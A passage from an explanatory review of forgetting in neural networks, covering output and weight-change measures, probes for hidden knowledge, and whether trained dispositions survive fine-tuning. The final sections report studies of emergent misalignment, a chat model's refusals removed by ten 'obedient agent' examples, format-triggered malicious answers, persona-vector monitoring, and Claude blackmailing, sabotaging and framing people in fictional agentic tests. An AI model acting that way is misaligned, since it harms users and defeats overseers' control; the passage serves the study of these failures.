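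*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting when models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned from one dataset. On a second dataset, KL was often negatively correlated with forgetting of instruction following. Both results are weak evidence because each correlation was calculated from only six data points.

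### New inputs as a stand-in for old ones

Shenfeld and colleagues measured output change on the new task, whereas functional stability concerns the old one. They chose the new task because nobody can list all the tasks a large language model learned earlier. In the small network, they could easily have measured the change on the old task's clothing images, but none of the output measures they compared does this.

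The two-input network shows how the substitution can fail. Before further training, its output for the new example is 6, and the target is 10. If the output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, every exact solution has the same new-task KL divergence, ½(10 − 6)² = 8, however much it changes the old answer. One solution changes only v and leaves the old answer at 6, while unprotected gradient descent moves it to about 8.4, a divergence of about 2.8 on the old example.

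In the parity experiment, by contrast, the two tasks were closely tied. Digits and clothing shared the same ten output units, with one extra input indicating the task. Training the network to label every digit 0 or 1 pushes down the other eight outputs, which the network needs for eight kinds of clothing. This may partly explain why new-task KL predicted forgetting so well there.

Output change on the old task has a much tighter connection with forgetting. If a network has fully learned a task, its probabilities p match the true ones. Suppose further training changes them to q. The average rise in the usual classification loss is then

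−Σ p·log q + Σ p·log p = KL(p‖q)

*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) proves that, for any architecture and training procedure, forward KL on old data equals forgetting when forgetting is defined as a rise in loss. Forward KL therefore measures this kind of forgetting rather than predicting it. Accuracy can behave differently because it doesn't measure changes in confidence.

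Störk also shows when a measure of weight change gives the same answer. If the features φ are frozen and only a linear readout learns, a weight change Δ raises the old task's squared-error loss by

½ ΔᵀΣΔ

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the old inputs. Weight changes in directions that the old features never occupy do no harm. If the features vary equally in all directions, Σ is proportional to the identity matrix and plain distance is enough. That helps explain why He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, can treat forgetting as drift in the weights. Their linear theory assumes Gaussian features, and finds that freezing most weights causes less forgetting than training them all when successive tasks need similar weights. In deep networks the features move and the sensitivities change. There, the correlation between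 Störk's fixed-sensitivity prediction and actual forgetting fell to about 0.4, while the identity for outputs remained exact.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, bring the distinction between old and new inputs to reinforcement learning. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

B·√(H·D/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H the maximum answer length and D the average KL divergence per token, measured on old prompts and the old model's own answers. The guarantee is weak in practice. With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 per token limits the loss to 10 percentage points, but at 0.02 the limit is 100 points, which rules out nothing.

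Luo and colleagues also argue that earlier studies made RL look safer than it is, by testing it on similar tasks or on datasets so old that the model could have seen them in its original training. They test on a sequence of five recent image-and-text tasks: medical questions, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO and GSPO are standard RL algorithms, and CPO is the method they propose.

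| Training | Just after learning each task | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on new-task inputs | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

RL clearly forgets here, though still less than SFT. Luo and colleagues conclude that the ordinary KL penalty doesn't reliably reduce forgetting, because it applies to the wrong inputs. For this model, the penalty did cut forgetting from about 11 points to 6.5, but it didn't improve final accuracy consistently across model sizes. Chen and colleagues likewise found that removing the penalty from GRPO made little difference in most of their settings. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) avoids the problem of wrong inputs by measuring the divergence on the tasks the model is supposed to retain.

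CPO constrains the weights, even though weight change predicted forgetting poorly in the small network. After each task, it identifies the weights that changed most and penalises further changes to them. Divergence on old tasks was much lower than with GSPO. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO alone, so the choice of weights mattered. The form of the penalty mattered as much, since CPO penalises the absolute size of each change and a squared penalty on the same weights reached only 57.4%. Luo and colleagues explain that a squared penalty allows small changes in many weights at once, which can add up to a large change in what the model does.

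## When performance falls but the knowledge remains

In the reverse of drift, a network sometimes starts to fail an old task even though its activity still carries the information the task needs. A drop in accuracy doesn't show whether that information has been lost, because accuracy measures only the readout's output.

### What a refitted probe recovers

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, point out that reordering the units below a fixed readout can ruin a network's score even though no information is lost. After the network had learned new tasks, they therefore refitted a linear probe for the old task and counted only the drop in the probe's accuracy as forgetting.

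In one experiment, a network learned half the classes of CIFAR-10 and then the other half. Its accuracy on the first half fell from about 85% to 63.6%, but the accuracy of a probe refitted to its last block of layers fell only 5.7 points, to 80.1%. Probes on the two earliest blocks improved slightly. The probe on the next-to-last block lost about one point, even though an earlier study had found a CKA of only 0.31 between that block's activity before and after the second task, which suggests a large change.

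The gap was wider on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes. By the end of training, accuracy on the first task had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a refitted probe reached 64.8%. Making the network four times as wide barely changed the output accuracy (21.2%) but raised the probe's accuracy to 70.5%, so measuring only the outputs would have missed the benefit of width.

Some of this hidden performance was easy to recover. Davari and colleagues trained a network with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, and took no other measure against forgetting. At the end of training, they ran five stored images per class through the network and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average activity. Accuracy on the first task was 48.0%, compared with 36.2% for Learning without Forgetting.

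### Loss measured against what the task added

A refitted probe can succeed even if the network retained nothing about the task, because features learned from other photographs may be good enough for the probe to learn it afresh. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, even a probe on the earliest block reached about 64% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore compared each loss with what training on the task had added:

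relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy now) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose training on a five-class task raises output accuracy from 20%, which is chance, to 85%, and later tasks bring it down to 25%. The network has lost 60 of the 65 points it gained, or 92%. A refitted probe might have reached 70% before the task because of features learned from earlier tasks, then risen to 85% and fallen to 71%. The probe has lost 14 points rather than 60, but it gained only 15, so it has lost 93% of its gain.

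Hess and colleagues trained an image network on 19 such tasks from MiniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. By this measure, forgetting was about as severe in the network's features as in its outputs, except in the first few tasks.

To investigate the exceptions, they trained more networks on the same sequence with one task left out. Just after the first task, a probe for that task was 23.4 points more accurate in the network trained on it than in the one that skipped it. After all 19 tasks, the difference was 0.1 points (standard error 0.4), so whatever had survived from the first task could also be learned from the others.

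This weakens the case that networks retain more knowledge than their outputs suggest, since several of the most striking figures from Davari and colleagues are for the first task in a sequence. Their probes do show that the network remains a good starting point for relearning the old task, but that may be because of the other tasks it has trained on rather than any memory of the old one.

When the network forgot features, it also became less useful for tasks it had never seen. Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and fitted one probe to the activity of all the copies together. On a task that none of the copies had trained on, accuracy improved by 27.4% after the first task, compared with 9.3% for the ordinary network. The combined copies have far more units, but the conclusion held when the researchers reduced the copies' activity to fewer dimensions. Learning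 without Forgetting came between the combined copies and the ordinary network. It also retained some information specific to the old task, which replay of 20 images per class did not.

### Facts that no other task can supply

Language models allow a cleaner test, because they can store facts that can't be inferred from anything else. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a language model from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same people. This second stage taught the model to answer questions but gave it no new facts. Finally, they trained it on questions and answers about another 20,000 people.

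Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, and later rose slowly to about 20%. To test whether the facts were still there, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout training, trained each for one pass on half of the old question data, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that second half stayed near 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and was still 96% for the checkpoint from the end of training on the new people.

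The objection to image probes is weak here because birthdays were assigned at random from 67,200 possibilities, so practising on one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. (Place of work is an exception, since it follows from the employer.) The ordinary accuracy curve counts only the first token of the answer, while the recovery test is stricter and requires the whole answer to be right, so the comparison if anything understates how much the model retained.

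Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. They support this with their finding that the weight changes in the first 150 steps lay in nearly the same directions as those that had taught the model to answer questions, as if training were undoing the earlier changes. But the new questions had the same format as the old ones, so it is puzzling that learning to answer them should undo the skill of answering.

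Most of the methods tested didn't prevent the loss. With no protection, the model answered 11.2% of the old questions correctly at the end. EWC raised this to 13.5%, while freezing the input embeddings and the lowest layers raised it to 44.2%. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 76.9%, well below the 96% in the recovery test.

They found a similar pattern in safety training. Llama 2 Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model, resisted every harmful request in a standard benchmark. After training on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, it resisted none. Further training on ten harmful requests, paired with refusals from the original model, made it resist about 99% of them again. This is weaker evidence that something had survived, because much the same refusal suits every request in the benchmark, and ten examples might be enough to teach it from scratch.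 Ruling that out would require training a model that had never had safety training on the same ten refusals.

### A collapse that partly reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found conditions in which hidden facts return without retraining on them. They also used invented biographies, but controlled which answers the old and new people shared. They split the possible answers for each attribute, such as birthplace, into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in group B from the other. After a transformer had learned both groups, the researchers trained it only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's half.

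Recall of group B hardly changed at first. Recall of group A fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% as the model learned the new people, and then gradually fell to 75%. Palit and colleagues call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly, with no collapse.

In a simpler transformer with only attention layers, recall of group A fell as low as 12%. Even then, for 86% of group A's facts, the right answer ranked first among the birthplaces of people in group A. Most of the errors came from the model ranking the new people's birthplaces above the correct one, rather than from mixing up birthplaces within group A.

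### Why the old facts move together

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much smaller network that stores each fact as a link from a key (whom and what the question is about) to an answer. The key for fact i is

kᵢ = √α·μ + √(1−α)·eᵢ

Here μ is a part that all keys share, just as questions about birthplace share their wording. The random part eᵢ is specific to the fact, and α sets how much is shared. The network computes a hidden state hᵢ = W₁kᵢ, rescales it to a fixed length, and multiplies it by a second matrix, W₂, to score the answers.

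Learning a new fact b changes W₁, and this also moves the hidden state of an old fact a, by an amount that depends on how much their keys overlap:

dhₐ/dt = −(1/n)·Σ_b (k_b·kₐ)·δ_b

where n is the number of new facts and δ_b is the error gradient at the new fact's hidden state. In a space with many dimensions, the random parts of two keys are almost at right angles, so every overlap k_b·kₐ is close to α. This gives

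dhₐ/dt ≈ −α·δ̄

where δ̄ is the average of the δ_b. Nothing on the right depends on the old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction by the same amount. The average error also has a consistent direction at first. The network spreads its guesses about the new people over both halves of the answers, while the right answers all lie in one half, so nearly every correction pushes towards that half.

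Suppose the network gives Boston, the right answer to an old question, a score of 8. The next-best city in Boston's half scores 5, and the best city in the other half scores 4. A shift that adds 5 to every city in the other half raises its best city to 9, so the network answers wrongly, but Boston is still three points ahead of the next city in its own half.

This shift, like the one in the earlier two-unit example, preserves the relational geometry once the mean is subtracted. The earlier shift left the output unchanged because it lay in the readout's null space, but this one changes the output because it lies in the readout's range. The answers to old facts can therefore change even when the relational geometry is stable and the information that distinguishes those facts remains.

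The shared shift also happens much faster than the network learns individual facts. A new fact's own error affects its hidden state with weight 1/n, while the component common to all the errors affects every state with weight α. In the simulations, n was 128 and α was 0.5, so the common component had 64 times the weight. The network learned which half the new answers came from well before it learned which answer went with which person.

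### How normalisation withdraws the shift

Normalisation rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, so when one component grows, the others shrink. If the part specific to a fact has length 3 and makes up the whole state, adding a shift of length 4 at right angles to it brings the total length to 5. After rescaling, the specific part is only three fifths as long as it would be without the shift.

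At the start of training, the specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. Shrinking them reduces the error, so training enlarges the shift. Later, when they point to the right answers, the shift gets in their way and training reduces it. Let s be the size of the shift, σ the length of the specific part, and d the number of hidden units. Then approximately

ds/dt = α·√d·σ·(σ·γ_sh − s·γ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

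γ_sh measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the specific parts. Once the predictions have moved to the correct half, γ_sh is close to zero, because the shared direction doesn't separate answers within a half. After that, the shift grows while γ_ind is negative and shrinks once γ_ind is positive. The same weights produce the shift for old and new facts, so removing it for the new facts also makes the old ones accessible again.

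Without normalisation, the equation becomes ds/dt = α·γ_sh, which has no term to reverse the shift. In simulations of that version, performance on the old facts never recovered.

The turning point therefore depends on how well the model has learned the new facts, not on the number of training steps. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size of the attention-only transformer, the lowest point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but by then the model always had 36% to 44% of the new facts right. With fewer new facts, the lowest point came at a later stage of learning them.

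Recovery is incomplete because the pull weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, and because W₂ keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. The approximation also leaves out a slower kind of damage. The random parts of the keys overlap slightly, so each new fact pushes each old state a little in its own direction. Nothing reverses these pushes, so they accumulate and cause the erosion. When the network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer for a random new fact.

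Preventing the collapse did little to reduce the final loss of old facts. When the researchers blocked the shared part of every update to W₁, the small network never collapsed, but it ended with 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% when they did not intervene. Similarly, replaying 16 of the 128 old facts during training raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

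### Restoring recall in trained transformers

If a shared shift causes the collapse in full transformers too, removing it should restore recall of the old facts. Palit and colleagues calculated how the answer scores for each old fact had changed since training on the new people began, averaged this change over all the old facts about the same attribute, and subtracted the average. When recall of group A was at its lowest in the standard transformer, this raised it from 53% to 99%. The average change alone produced a shallower collapse than the real one. It brought many old facts close to failure, and the changes specific to each fact then made them fail.

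In an ordinary language model, old facts come up in many wordings, so there is no single set of scores to average. The researchers instead edited each weight matrix in the transformer blocks, removing the strongest single direction (the top singular component) of its total change since the new training began. They tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with one billion parameters, using 422 general facts, of which it initially got 87% right. In one run, they trained it on new facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, and in the other, on facts about real products and their manufacturers.

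| New facts | Step | Old facts right: as trained | Old facts right: edited | New facts right: as trained | New facts right: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The edit also removes much of the new learning, so it might only be undoing some of the training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing the edited model with an earlier version from the same run that had the same accuracy on the new facts. For real products, with both at 66% on the new facts, the edited model got 79% of the old facts right and the earlier version got 72%. The edit is therefore better than going back to an earlier point in training, but the 7-point advantage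 is much smaller than the rise from 55% to 79% suggests.

Without editing, the old facts partly returned only in the run with invented people. The researchers suggest this is because a product's type gives a clue to its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker. On their account, the shared direction therefore keeps helping with the new facts, so training never removes it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differ in other ways and that they studied only one pretrained model. Most real training data contains regularities like those in the product data, so it would be unwise to count on old knowledge returning by itself.

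### Rotated, faded and crowded features

A shared shift is only one way for a readout to lose track of information. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, offer a more general description. They treat a layer's activity as a sum of features:

a(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)·φᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) measures how strongly a pattern, such as "yellow", is present in the input, and the vector φᵢ gives the direction and strength with which the layer represents that pattern. Further training can rotate φᵢ or change its length.

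A readout that still relies on the old direction or length will then misread the feature. Masip and colleagues call this readout misalignment, and refitting the readout can repair it. They distinguish it from a loss of capacity, the extent to which a feature has a direction of its own:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

The sum covers every feature in the layer, including i. Capacity is 1 if the feature is at right angles to all the others, and falls as other features overlap with it. In the table, two features share a layer with two units.

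| State of the two features | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Length 1, at right angles | 1 | 1 |
| Both rotated by 90 degrees | 1 | 1 |
| Length 1, at 60 degrees to each other | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| At 60 degrees, with the first faded to length 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |

In the second row, an old readout would fail but a refitted one would work perfectly. The losses of capacity in the last two rows need not be permanent in an example this small, although Masip and colleagues treat them as irrecoverable. If the first feature is (1, 0) and the second is (0.5, 0.87), a readout with weights 1 and −0.58 responds fully to the first and not at all to the second. The loss becomes permanent when a feature becomes too weak to distinguish from noise, or when a layer has more features than units, because no readout can then isolate one feature from all the others. Researchers think large networks represent more features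 than they have units, so the measure is useful there.

Masip and colleagues simulated a layer with 80 features and 20 units as it learned five tasks in sequence. When tasks shared all their features and used them in the same way, the accuracy score on old tasks still fell by 21%, but a refitted probe lost almost nothing. The later tasks had lengthened the features, so the old readouts produced outputs that were too large. When the tasks used the same features in opposite ways, the score fell by 33% and even a refitted probe lost 16%, although the features' capacity had gone up. What can be recovered therefore depends on the arrangement of the features as well as their capacity, because a readout may depend on two features cancelling each other's interference.

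The features of a real network aren't known in advance, so the researchers used a crosscoder to estimate them in a vision transformer trained on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and trucks. A crosscoder is a separate network, trained here on the activity of all five checkpoints together. It finds one set of features for all the checkpoints but gives each feature its own vector at each one. As the transformer learned later tasks, the vectors for an earlier task's five most important features generally became shorter, while their overlap with other features changed little.

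The researchers then built a new readout for each old task from the features' current vectors, weighting each vector by its feature's original importance. This should have restored the old accuracy if misalignment had been the only problem. It did for the first task, which shared features with the second, but it barely helped the others. The researchers concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting.

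That conclusion is tentative, as Masip and colleagues say, because the experiment was small and a crosscoder only approximates a network's features. The new readouts were also built by formula rather than fitted to the old images. A fitted readout might have recovered more, because it could have learned to suppress whatever was masking the faded features. Overlap seemed to matter more when the network had to choose among all the classes it had seen so far, not just the two in each task.

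### Telling hidden knowledge from erased knowledge

| Test | What the tester needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refit a linear probe | old inputs and labels | the probe may learn the task afresh from general features |
| Retrain on some old items, test on the rest | some of the old data | the retraining may teach the rest, unless the items are independent |
| Rank the right answer among similar ones | old questions and answers | it detects only a general bias towards other kinds of answer |
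| Remove the strongest direction of each weight update | the old weights, and old questions for scoring | it also removes new learning |
| Keep training on the new data | time, and old questions for scoring | facts may stay hidden, or erode before they return |

The first two tests need a comparison with a network that never learned the old material. If that network does equally well after the same retraining, the test has measured how easy the material is to learn. Hess and colleagues ran this comparison for images and found almost no memory specific to the old task. The comparison is less necessary for Zheng and colleagues' random facts, because a model that had never seen the biographies could do little better than guess.

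If recall returns after an edit that adds no information about the old facts, the facts must have been stored. If recall doesn't return, the facts may be gone or stored in a form the method can't reach. For example, a linear probe can't detect information that only a nonlinear readout could extract. Claims that knowledge has been erased therefore always depend on which methods researchers have tried.

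Stored knowledge doesn't help a deployed system that can't use it. At the end of training, Zheng and colleagues' model still held about 96% of the old facts, but it would usually have answered questions about them incorrectly. To repair such a model, its operator has to notice the loss and have either some of the old data or the old weights. The repair may also damage newer knowledge. In OLMo, the edit that raised recall of old facts from 38% to 70% cut recall of new ones from 90% to 40%.

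## Keeping a behavioural disposition through further training

It is harder to notice when a model loses a disposition, such as refusing harmful requests, than when it loses facts. The model can lose part of the disposition and still get the same score on every test its developer runs.

### What a perfect score rules out

Suppose a model behaves well on all of 3,000 test prompts. If it misbehaves on a share p of prompts, and each test prompt is an independent draw, its chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% at

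p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A model at that limit would still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to 0.001% would require 300,000 prompts without a failure.

Perfect scores before and after further training are also weak evidence that nothing changed. If training raised the failure rate fifty-fold, from one prompt in 100,000 to one in 2,000, the new model would still have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 prompts.

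These figures assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the model's actual use. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that the rate of a behaviour can vary greatly with the type of prompt. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% code with hidden security flaws and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, were malicious. The figure rose to 22.3% when an instruction told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the coding data.

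If 1% of a model's use resembled those coding prompts and the test contained none of them, about 2,230 uses in a million would go wrong even if the test found no failures. A random sample of 3,000 real uses would include about 30 such prompts, and the chance of seeing no failure would be roughly one in 800. Repeating the same questions doesn't help, because the standard test has only eight, and thousands of answers to them give a precise failure rate for those eight but no information about other questions.

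Tests of other things can't replace a test of the disposition itself. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on answers written in a malicious character changed models' behaviour across many subjects but hardly affected their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Even a test of refusals can miss such a change. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues gave a standard set of harmful requests to a model that had begun giving harmful answers to innocent questions, and saw no strong sign that anything was wrong.

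### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a small amount of training on a narrow task can change a model's dispositions far outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

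Training on either of two control datasets had no such effect. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. So the flawed code alone didn't seem to be responsible. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the second dataset gave malicious answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions were worded like the teaching requests.

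Other studies have reproduced the basic effect in different settings. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues obtained it by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also by reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues measured it in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). Before fine-tuning, 0.08% of the model's answers to general questions were both coherent and clearly harmful. This rose to 4% after training on insecure code, and to 20–26% after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice.

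Wang and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary forgetting, in which new training overwrites safety training, does not fully explain emergent misalignment. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became broadly malicious to a similar degree as the safety-trained version. With reinforcement learning, however, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it, so safety training may offer some protection there.

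How little of the network has to change is clearest from work by Turner and colleagues (2025), which Wang and colleagues describe. They produced the effect with a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. Separately, they report models with 14 billion parameters that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. A rank-one adapter is the smallest kind of LoRA adapter, ρ·b·aᵀ, where a and b are single columns of numbers. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. If h is the activity entering the layer, the adapter changes the layer's output by

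ρ·(a·h)·b

The change is always along b, and the prompt affects only its size. If a responds to a feature that most prompts share, the change pushes nearly every answer in the same direction. This resembles the shared shift that hid old facts in Palit and colleagues' transformers, though here the shift affects what kind of answer the model gives.

Low rank limits how many directions the layer can change in, but not how far it moves, and Rao and colleagues' replication used a large ρ. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, becoming harmful in general takes a smaller weight change than becoming harmful on one subject only, and the general solution is also more stable.

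### Movement along trait directions

If narrow training often pushes a model in the same internal direction, a developer might detect the push before the model's behaviour changes. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to look for it. To compute the vector for a trait such as "evil", a researcher has a model answer the same questions under two instructions, one to show the trait and one to be helpful. A second model discards answers that didn't follow their instruction. The vector is the average activity at one layer during the remaining trait answers, minus the average during the remaining helpful ones.

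A developer can then measure how far further training has moved the model along v:

s = (h̄′ − h̄)·v / ‖v‖

where h̄ and h̄′ are the average activity before and after training. Suppose a layer has two units and v points along the first. One round of training moves the average activity from (1, 1) to (2, 5), and another moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The first covers a distance of 4.1 but moves only 1 along the trait direction. The second covers a distance of only 2, all of it along the trait direction, so it is the more worrying of the two.

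According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that such vectors predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces and can be used to control them. Wang and colleagues reached a similar result without choosing a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million features, picked the 1,000 whose activity increased most during harmful fine-tuning, and tested which of these changed the model's behaviour when raised or lowered. The feature with the strongest effect responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". The increase in its activity distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

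The same feature also gave an early warning of malicious behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers, and malicious behaviour appeared only once the share of bad answers reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. The toxic persona feature had already risen at 5%, where the models still scored zero on the behavioural test. This predicts how another copy of the model would behave if trained on more bad data, not what the 5% model will do later. But the 5% model may not have been as harmless as its score suggests. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on a mixture with 5% insecure code, and these misbehaved when the prompt asked for a Python string. The rise in the feature could reflect a disposition that the standard questions don't bring out, although nobody has measured the feature and tested prompts like these in the same model.

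Researchers have also intervened on these directions to test whether they affect behaviour or only correlate with it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, raised single features in four open models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Lowering features in misaligned models brought the rate back near its original level. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a stronger test, which kept a small set of persona directions out of the fine-tuning. After two passes through the data, 0.024% of answers were broadly misaligned, compared with 25.3% without the restriction. Removing the same directions from an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers worked less well. Either this later removal was a weaker intervention, or a trained disposition can also affect the output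 without these directions.

The forecasts have limits. Some of the variation in alignment scores across questions predates the harmful training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict a fine-tuned model's scores on different questions from the original model's activity on those questions. A vector can also track only the trait it was built for. Most of the successful forecasts come from short fine-tuning runs that change little else in the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether its map of traits would still hold after fine-tuning.

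### Through several stages of training

Companies train language models in stages, starting with pretraining on a large body of text. They usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then training on preferences between answers (often by direct preference optimisation, or DPO) and reinforcement learning. A disposition learned in one stage has to persist through the later stages to be present in the final model.

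Some behavioural dispositions evidently survive further training. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models pretrained on more text about well-behaved AI remained better aligned than the baselines after identical SFT and DPO. SFT used 2.15 million conversations and DPO used 270,000 preference pairs, and both included safety examples. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives a possible reason. Persona vectors taken from early in the pretraining of OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, could still steer the finished model. Post-training mainly changed how strongly the model expressed the corresponding traits, and most of the suppression happened during DPO.

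*Value Drifts* (2025) seems to disagree about which stage matters. In small Llama and Qwen models, SFT largely set the models' stances on contested topics, and preference training changed them very little. However, a stance on a political question differs from a trait like malice, and a preference dataset that seldom contrasts different stances provides little signal for changing them. The order of stages could matter too. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training sequences, because a single sequence can't separate the effect of a stage from what the model inherited.

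Wang and colleagues tried to reverse the misalignment of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by training it further on secure code. Within 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the broad misalignment nearly as well, to 0.5%, but the resulting model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

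Rao and colleagues found that such recoveries can be misleading. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples and then resisted the second round of risky ones. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the recovered model could be misaligned again. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that earlier alignment training leaves a trace that makes realignment faster than the original training, even after the safe behaviour has weakened. Given Rao and colleagues' result, studies that measure the speed of realignment should check that the good and bad data differ only in what they advise.

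Recovery can also depend on the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but with the Python instruction the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. This estimate is rough, since it represents only about ten answers out of 2,400 if it pools all three training runs. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Mixing good and bad data in one stage produced much higher rates, and is closer to what would happen if a few bad examples slipped into a company's dataset.

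### What makes good behaviour carry over

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed account of how to instil a disposition that extends beyond its training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a failure called agentic misalignment. In fictional scenarios where Claude acted on its own with access to tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to protect its goals.

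The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios like those in the test, using only transcripts in which it behaved well. Misconduct only fell from 22% to 15%. Regenerating the answers so that the model also explained the ethics of its choice reduced misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

A dataset one twenty-eighth the size, and quite different from the test, produced the same result. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, without acting or using tools. The quality of the answers mattered most. When Claude didn't revise each answer against its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, the misconduct rate was 19%.

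The smaller dataset also did better on a broader automated audit, whereas training on scenarios like the test had improved the test score without improving held-out audits. Such training can leave a developer worse off, because the developer loses a test that could have detected the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training did include such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations very different from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on scenarios like the test.

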